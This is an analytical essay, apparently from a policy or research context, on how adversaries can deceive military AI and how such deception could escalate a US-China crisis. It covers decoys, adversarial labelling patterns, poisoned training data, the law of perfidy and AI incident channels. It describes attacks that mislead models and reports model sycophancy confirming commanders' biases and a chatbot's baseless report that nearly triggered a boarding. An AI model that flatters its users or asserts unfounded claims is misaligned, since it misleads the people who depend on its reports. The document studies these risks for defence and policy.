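If an army installs one model in a thousand drones, any flaw in the model exists in all of them. A decoy with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each analyst will fool three who judge it independently only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). Three drones that run the same software on nearly identical pictures will give the same answer, so the chance that all three are wrong stays close to 30 per cent, and the commander learns almost nothing from their agreement. Real cases lie between these two, since analysts from the same school share mistakes and drones at different angles record different pictures. Copying also helps the defender, who can send a corrected model to every drone but has to retrain analysts one at a time.

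A deceived model may also report high confidence. Many classifiers compute a score s for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the formula

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the sum runs over every class the model has. If the decoy scores 6 for "gun", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "empty ground", the model reports "gun" with 98 per cent confidence. That figure compares a gun with a lorry and with empty ground. It isn't the probability that the gun is real, because the model has no class for decoys. If the designers added one and the object scored 6 for that as well, the confidence in "gun" would drop to 49 per cent.

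The number of decoys matters too. If the enemy sets out 80 of them among 20 real guns, and the detector marks 90 per cent of each as guns, it raises 90 alerts, 18 of them for real guns. A human analyst can be just as sure and just as wrong, but her superior can ask what she based her judgement on. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) says something similar of command in general: technology has made the battlefield more transparent but hasn't eliminated uncertainty, which is now better hidden in every link of the chain of command.

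A deceiver can benefit even from being found out. A commander who discovers that 72 of his 90 targets were rubber decoys may stop acting on the detector's alerts, and then the 18 real guns are safe too. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* recalls that American troops in Vietnam received the M16 rifle without cleaning kits and with little training, and lost trust in it when it jammed in firefights. A soldier knows when his rifle has jammed, but the commander can't tell which alerts are false, so he doesn't know when he can safely rely on the detector again. He would do better to distrust it only in the conditions where it failed, but for that he needs to know why it failed.

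### Is deception AI's main weakness?

In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, Tangredi (2021), a former US Navy captain at the Naval War College, argues that deception is the main reason AI could fail in a conflict between great powers. He starts from Sun Tzu's maxim that war is the way of deception. Companies design commercial AI on the assumption that nobody is trying to deceive it, and the Pentagon has built its military AI on commercial products.

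Tangredi invites readers to mislead an online shop's algorithm by clicking on tennis rackets. It will soon classify them as tennis players, even if they have never held a racket. The algorithm is a statistical program, and only a sensor that recorded whether they had set foot on a court could correct it. Tangredi concludes that sensors matter more than algorithms and that spending on AI shouldn't outrun spending on sensors. Before buying an AI system, he would ask whether it has reliable data when an enemy is interfering, whether its advice is still reasonable when only some of the data is correct, and whether it can recognise false data.

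He also thinks American forces have lost the habit of worrying about deception. Since the Cold War they have fought Iraq, the Taliban, Serbia and Libya, none of which could mislead the American sensor network about a whole campaign, but China and Russia could. In a note he adds that DARPA's GARD programme doesn't solve this problem, because defending a model against barely perceptible disturbances is different from countering large-scale deception in the field.

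One reply is that better sensors and training on decoys reduce the weakness. Tangredi partly concedes this by recommending sensors. If the army in the example retrained its detector on pictures of inflatable guns, the detector might mark only 10 per cent of the decoys but also only 75 per cent of the real guns. The army would miss three more guns than before, but 15 of its 23 alerts would be correct, about two thirds instead of a fifth. The enemy could respond with a new design of decoy, or by making real guns look like inflatable ones, so the army would have to keep retraining.

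A more basic objection is that Tangredi doesn't compare AI with people who have the same information. A shop assistant who saw only the customer's clicks would also take her for a tennis player. Deception threatens anyone who relies on incomplete data gathered from a distance. AI adds to the danger when many copies of a system make the same mistake, or when a system acts on a mistake before anyone has checked.

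### What PLA authors say about their own side

PLA authors have reason to worry because others want to deceive their models too. Besides the Taiwanese proposals for false signatures, *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, from the American think tank FPRI, recommends planting false indicators in open sources that PLA models might learn from.

In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders could develop "technology dependency" and amplify biases in the training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and holding wargames in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool, and for wargames that show instructors when and why an officer overrides a wrong algorithm.

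Such training works only if the instructors also count the times an officer overrides a correct algorithm. In a drill with 100 alerts, 20 of them wrong, an officer might overrule 30, catching 16 of the wrong ones but also rejecting 14 that were right. The share of correct decisions would rise only from 80 to 82 per cent. "Cognitive consistency" could also backfire, since an operator who has learned to reason like the tool may make the same mistakes. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, uses a similar term, "cognitive fit", and argues that the US Army should consider how well people and machines work together, not just how reliable the model is.

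PLA Daily returned to the subject in June 2026 with an article on AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper called this a "severe threat". It blamed the way developers train models on human feedback, and feared that commanders would end up in "information cocoons", with the software confirming plans they had already chosen. Researchers abroad had already raised the problem in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), which examines AI that helps plan military operations, including the choice of targets.

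An enemy could exploit a model's sycophancy without having caused it. If a commander expects artillery near the bridge and asks a sycophantic model whether the four objects in the field are guns, his expectation makes a yes more likely. If the objects are decoys, both the commander's bias and the model's help the enemy, so the classical kind of deception works through the machine.

AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* lists the article's remedies, which are fairly concrete. Developers should test before deployment whether a model keeps to the facts under pressure. Systems that advise commanders should present their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusion, and alternative explanations. Staffs should routinely check one model against others, hold wargames with an opponent, and keep people in charge. Checking models against each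 other helps only if they make different mistakes, which copies of the same model won't.

PLA Daily also keeps repeating that people must make the final decision. Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) reports a keyword search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number giving the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so much of the increase reflects growing interest in the subject. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that algorithms are good at fast calculation and recognising patterns, while people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear responsibility. Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial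 Intelligence* (2024), published in the Chinese navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, urged readers to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything.

PLA Daily recommended on New Year's Eve 2024 that "humans plan and AI executes", DT Next reported. This division of work does not guarantee protection from deception, because a detector identifies targets before anyone plans. A person who keeps full control of the plan may still base it on a false detection, such as four rubber guns identified as real ones.

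Politics may make officers less willing to overrule a machine. Lim describes purges that had left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled and removed commanders with the experience needed for such judgement. He found about 340 articles linking AI to data quality, including a warning that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. None linked poor data to officers who file false reports out of fear for their careers. Lim notes that false reporting affects software that uses readiness and supply reports far more than software that reads sensor data, so it wouldn't make a detector worse at recognising a decoy.

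### Does human review stop the attack?

Human review stops a deception only when the reviewer can see what the detector got wrong. If a computed pattern makes the detector label a gun "bulldozer", anyone who looks at the picture will notice the error. A good inflatable gun fools the reviewer too, so the review takes time without correcting the error. When the detector misses a real gun, it raises no alert, and the reviewer has nothing to check unless analysts also look at a sample of the pictures in which the detector found nothing.

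At one minute per alert, a single analyst needs an hour and a half to check the 90 alerts in the example, and six analysts need 15 minutes. Mobile guns can fire and leave in less than 15 minutes. A deceiver can therefore gain time by adding decoys, which lengthen the review. PLA writers have been impatient with such delays. In 2021 PLA Daily called decisions based only on a commander's experience "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓) and pointed to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously.

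Reviewers may also defer to the machine. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) calls the safeguard of human review a myth. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that tools based on language models can weaken human judgement. In an experiment that Kahn and Michael Horowitz published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with and without advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the result gives some support to the PLA's plans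 for training.

Review is most useful when it brings in new information, such as a radar image or a second flight over the field.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows ruses and prohibits perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China joined in 1983, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. The inflatable battery is therefore lawful whether it fools an analyst or a detector. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that killing or wounding by perfidy is unlawful.

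Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with intent to betray that belief. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

The difficult case is a real gun with a pattern that makes the enemy's detector label it "ambulance". If an analyst sees the label and holds fire, and the gun then kills her comrades, the case fits the ordinary definition of perfidy, since the false label has misled a person about legal protection. If the label instead causes an autonomous drone to fly on, no person has been misled. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how the law applies to cyber warfare, records a disagreement among its legal experts about a comparable case, in which malware poses as a legitimate medical source and kills a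 commander through his pacemaker. Most of them thought that betraying the confidence of a computer system was enough, but others thought perfidy required a human being to be misled.

The minority's reading is closer to the wording of Article 37, which refers to belief, but the majority's better fits the article's purpose. Armies spare ambulances because they expect the enemy not to misuse that restraint. An army that had lost soldiers to false ambulances might remove the rule to spare ambulances from its drones' software, which would put real ones in danger.

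The label matters as well. A pattern that makes a detector output "rock" or nothing at all is camouflage, because it doesn't present the object as legally protected. A pattern that produces "civilian vehicle", the label Yang and colleagues wanted for tanks and warships, does. So does one that produces "ambulance", but if its designers wanted any wrong label and happened to get that one, they probably lacked the intent that perfidy requires.

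Using a false label to hide a gun that never fires doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone, so Article 37 wouldn't prohibit it. Article 38 separately bans misuse of the red cross and other recognised signals, even if nobody is hurt. Those signals include the radio and radar codes that identify medical aircraft to electronic equipment, so faking one is unlawful even if no human reads it. A computed pattern that looks like random blotches to a person probably falls outside Article 38, because it doesn't copy a recognised sign.

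Tricking the enemy's detector into labeling a hospital as an artillery battery would not be perfidy, because it invites an attack instead of restraint. It would still very probably be unlawful, because an army that deliberately steers the enemy's weapons onto a hospital is using those weapons to attack the hospital.

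## Could attacks on military AI escalate a crisis?

Attacks on military AI could make a crisis worse, mainly because a government may not know whether its software has failed on its own or an enemy has begun an attack. Such attacks are much less likely to cause a nuclear war, since the missiles a country keeps for retaliation don't need AI to survive. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger, escalate or prolong a war. The table describes five scenarios in which a deliberate attack causes the errors.

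| Path | How it might unfold |
|---|---|
| Sabotage found in a crisis | One side corrupts the other's model in peacetime; the corruption survives testing; the victim finds it during a confrontation, blames its rival, and takes it for the opening of an attack |
| Probing | One side sends aircraft or signals to learn how the enemy's software reacts; the defender thinks a strike is coming and raises its alert; the prober takes the alert for preparation for war |
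| Wrong target | Deception leads a weapon or an analyst to the wrong target; people die; their government believes the strike was deliberate and retaliates |
| Early strike | One side doubts that its AI will survive the enemy's first move, expects to fight much worse without it, and attacks while it still works |
| Blinded warning system | One side deceives warning software so that its conventional missiles get through; the same system warns of nuclear attack; its owner fears for its nuclear forces and disperses or launches them |

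If escalation took five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But a crisis makes several steps more likely at once, because a government that expects war is more likely to blame its rival for a fault and to see the fault as the start of an attack.

### Sabotage found in a crisis

Poisoned data can sit in a model for years, so its owner is unlikely to find it during a confrontation by chance. But armies check their equipment more carefully when they expect to fight, and those checks may uncover old sabotage during a crisis, when finding it is most dangerous.

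The army then has to decide whether an enemy caused the fault. Suppose checks find a serious fault in 50 per cent of models that an enemy has tampered with and 10 per cent of those it has not. In quiet times the army might put the chance of tampering at 10 per cent. Finding a fault should raise that to 36 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.14), so an ordinary error is still more likely. In a crisis the army might start at 40 per cent, and the same fault should raise that to 77 per cent (0.20 ÷ 0.26).

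Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls this a badly underestimated risk in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), an essay collection from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. She writes that governments increasingly treat system failures as hostile acts, because opaque and autonomous systems make it hard to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. By her account, a crisis could therefore escalate even if nobody had attacked the AI.

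The last step in this chain is the weakest, because sabotage planted years ago is poor evidence of what the enemy intends now. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied it. The United States published warnings and removed the intruders where it could, without using force. But it discovered them in peacetime, when it had months to investigate.

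### Probing the enemy's software

PLA analysts have recommended testing how an enemy's algorithms make decisions. In practice this means provoking a reaction and recording it, which may be hard to tell from an attack. In the PLA Daily essay of 7 May 2020 that also warned of "toxic data", Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote that unmanned submarines, unmanned aircraft and cyber software blur the lines between attack and defence and between reconnaissance and strike. They warned that an opponent might therefore mistake the use of these systems for a direct attack.

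Armies are used to being probed, so probing is less likely to lead to escalation than it seems. American reconnaissance aircraft have flown near the Soviet and Chinese coasts since the Cold War to make radars switch on. In 2001, one collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, but neither side attacked the other.

AI could increase the number of probes, because an army learns little about a model from one reaction and would want hundreds. If each probing flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision or a shooting, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 5 per cent with 50 flights and about 39 per cent with 500 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Using drones would reduce deaths but might also make the defender more willing to shoot.

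### A strike on the wrong target

In September 2026 CNN reported that AI had nearly caused a strike of this kind without any enemy deceiving it. According to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) gives a similar account. Both accounts are second-hand, and the Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's story.

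An enemy could try to cause the same mistake by planting false shipping records, but it would have little control over the result. A particular mistake is harder to cause than just any mistake, and an enemy that wanted a missile to miss might not know where it would land instead. In the CNN case, one careful reader was enough to stop the operation, but a better forgery might have convinced that reader too.

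A mistaken strike doesn't automatically lead to retaliation. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, after the CIA had relied on outdated maps. Many people in China never believed it was an accident, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but the two governments eventually agreed on compensation. If an enemy had caused the bombing by fooling an AI model, the United States would have found it even harder to prove that the bombing was an accident. It would have had to show the Chinese government the software, the input and how the input fooled the model, which would have revealed to other enemies how to do the same.

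### Striking before the AI fails

Xu and Yang also thought that AI would make war more likely to begin with a surprise attack. They imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly selects targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plans how to hit them. AI would speed up one side's decisions, so the other side would have less time to respond and be more tempted to strike first to avoid falling behind.

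They compare the race to acquire such systems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose a country scores 4 if it rushes to field unreliable AI while its rival waits, 3 if both wait, 2 if both rush and 1 if it waits while its rival rushes. Rushing gains a country one point whatever its rival does, so both rush and score 2 instead of 3. This could explain why armies would deploy AI they know an enemy can deceive. In the same Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes a similar outcome, in which the two countries win the race but lose their security. He thinks the term "security dilemma" is too mild, because each side is seeking an advantage, not just protecting what it has.

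A decision to attack first has a different logic, because a country that expects its rival to hold back gains little by starting a war. Let F be the cost of a war that a country starts now with its AI working, S the cost of a war that begins after the enemy has disabled its AI, and p the chance that the enemy is about to attack. If the country waits, it pays S with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. Striking first is cheaper when

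F < pS, or p > F ÷ S

With F at 60 and S at 100, the country should strike only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. If it depends so heavily on vulnerable AI that S rises to 150, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. But if it also suspects that the enemy has already corrupted this AI, a war that it starts today may go badly too. If that raises F to, say, 90, the threshold returns to 60 per cent. The country therefore has more reason to strike early if it fears losing its AI later, but less if it doubts that the AI works now. An army with good manual backups has less reason to strike early, because losing its AI would raise S by less.

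*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a wargame with 580 players that tested a related fear. Teams managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states, and the researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Players who feared for their own system showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who trusted their cyber weapon planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerability encouraged players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

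That game involved hacking command systems and did not include poisoned data or adversarial examples. If its results carry over to AI, an army that believes it can disable the enemy's AI is more dangerous than one that fears its own could be disabled. That belief could easily be wrong, because an attacker in the field rarely learns whether a deception has worked.

Another wargame supports Xu and Yang's point about speed. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had players command forces with many autonomous systems in a future confrontation in Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game tested reliance on autonomous systems more than attacks on them, so it can't show whether deceiving them would have increased or reduced escalation.

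### Nuclear forces and their warning systems

Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) than Xu and Yang did that year. They call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) that makes existing forces more effective without creating a new form of war.

The nuclear part of their argument rests on second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack and reach the attacker's territory. As long as both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. Jia and Wang then ask whether AI could take it away:

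- AI can only process what sensors detect, and the side hiding its missiles can deceive the AI that searches for them.
- Drones with conventional warheads can't destroy hardened silos. They would also struggle to find every mobile launcher in mountain tunnels, and underwater drones would struggle to find every submarine.
- AI may help missile defences recognise warheads, but it doesn't give them faster or cheaper interceptors.

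They cite a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for the point about deception. It implies that some counter-AI operations would make nuclear war less likely. A camouflage pattern that hides a missile launcher from the enemy's reconnaissance software also protects the owner's ability to retaliate, which reduces any pressure to launch early.

Qi is less confident. He argues that intelligent reconnaissance could tempt the stronger side to try to destroy the other's nuclear forces, while the weaker side would face a "use it or lose it" choice. Jia and Wang may be right that the launchers would survive, but a government that doubted it could still panic.

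Jia and Wang's argument about conventional deterrence is weaker. They say that AI makes it easier for each side to destroy the other's bases, aircraft carriers and command centres, and that fear of these losses deters both. But if a weapon can disable the enemy's whole system, the side that uses it first also gains an advantage. They dismiss the theory that war is more likely when attack has the advantage over defence, calling it outdated in the information age. They also don't consider what happens to conventional deterrence if an enemy can corrupt the AI that the threatened retaliation depends on.

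Their main caveat is entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces use the same systems or are hard to tell apart. They quote an example from the Chinese researchers Zhao Tong and Li Bin. American underwater drones might hunt only China's attack submarines, but China could fear for its missile submarines and respond forcefully. The United States could then mistake that response for a provocation.

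Warning systems are entangled in the same way. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missile launches, so an enemy might attack their software just to help its conventional missiles get through. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a non-nuclear attack on warning systems could be grounds for considering a nuclear response. Whether an attack escalates that far depends on how much a country relies on warning. Jia and Wang argue that a country whose weapons can survive an attack doesn't need to launch them on warning, so its leaders have time to check the warning. The Pentagon has since reported that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. If so, China is becoming more dependent on software that an enemy might deceive.

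Tricking a model into reporting missiles that don't exist is more dangerous than hiding real ones from it, because hidden missiles raise no alarm and the model's owner won't feel blinded until they land. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An enemy that faked many missiles might produce a warning more like the attack he expected. Ground radars would still show nothing unless the enemy had deceived them too.

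### Could an attack on AI prevent bloodshed?

A soft kill can give a government an alternative to killing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off an air strike because it would have killed about 150 people in response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American newspapers reported that the United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian computers that controlled missile launches. The crisis eased for the time being. Jamming also has the advantage that the enemy's system recovers when the jamming stops, while poisoning is much harder to undo.

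Doubt may also slow armies down, because a commander who suspects that the enemy has deceived his software may wait for a second source. That would restore some of the decision time that Xu and Yang expected AI to remove. But this restraint depends on both sides doubting their AI. An army may not dare to wait if it thinks the other side trusts its AI and will act at once.

Cheap and bloodless methods may also tempt governments into conflicts they would otherwise avoid. Xu and Yang expected unmanned forces to greatly lower the threshold of war for this reason, because they cost little and reduce casualties. The victim may also see a soft kill as the first step of a physical attack rather than a milder substitute for one. Israel reportedly disrupted Syrian air defences electronically in 2007 just before it bombed a suspected nuclear reactor, so an air-defence commander whose screen suddenly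 goes blank has good reason to expect an air strike.

The law doesn't settle how serious a soft kill is, meaning an operation that disables a system without physically damaging it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch officers, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, discuss malware that uses AI to do this to military systems. One state may consider it an "attack" under the laws of war, which brings duties to protect civilians, while another considers it an ordinary military operation. They warn that this uncertainty may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold. Malware that targeted AI would raise the same problem, because the attacker could sincerely think it had shown restraint while the victim thought it had been attacked.

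### What have the United States and China agreed?

Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CCTV News, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their understanding does not restrict attacks on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That goes further than the Chinese wording, which would still let a human make the decision based on AI-generated warnings. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests extending the principle of human control to other nuclear powers and to powerful conventional weapons.

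In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither statement defines an incident. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology magazine, noted that the two sides had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

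Huxiu's commentator suspects that the near-boarding of the cargo ship prompted the channel, because CNN's report came out two days before the negotiators met. The timing is weak evidence, since the Los Angeles Times had reported in May that officials were discussing an emergency channel because they were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful AI model from the American company Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, had told Chinese television by early October that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still spoke of setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted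 that Bessent didn't say whether it was operating.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the planned channel to deal with harm that AI causes. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge cited an AI agent breaking into websites, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that the US and Chinese leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command. None of them mentioned attacks on military AI, which might not use AI themselves, for instance if an army put decoys in front of an enemy drone.

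Qi's proposal comes closer to covering such attacks. He wants a narrow channel for checking whether an AI anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, without deciding who is to blame. Each side would fill in a short template with the time of the event, the sector affected, its initial confidence about the cause, any signs of disguise, and what it had done to contain the problem. This could help most when the fault was an accident. If the other side had caused it, the victim would probably say nothing, because a report would confirm to the attacker that the attack had worked, and the attacker would probably deny involvement.

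Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said they had agreed on minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they "did not discuss" definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as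 a whole. Even a requirement to approve every strike wouldn't prohibit deceiving the software that advises the commander.

Ordinary military contacts may do more to contain the risk from probing. American and Chinese officers held talks on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November and on unsafe encounters from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. These talks can reduce the danger of a collision, whatever information an aircraft was sent to collect. Crisis communication also requires both sides to take calls, and China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and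 Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis begins.
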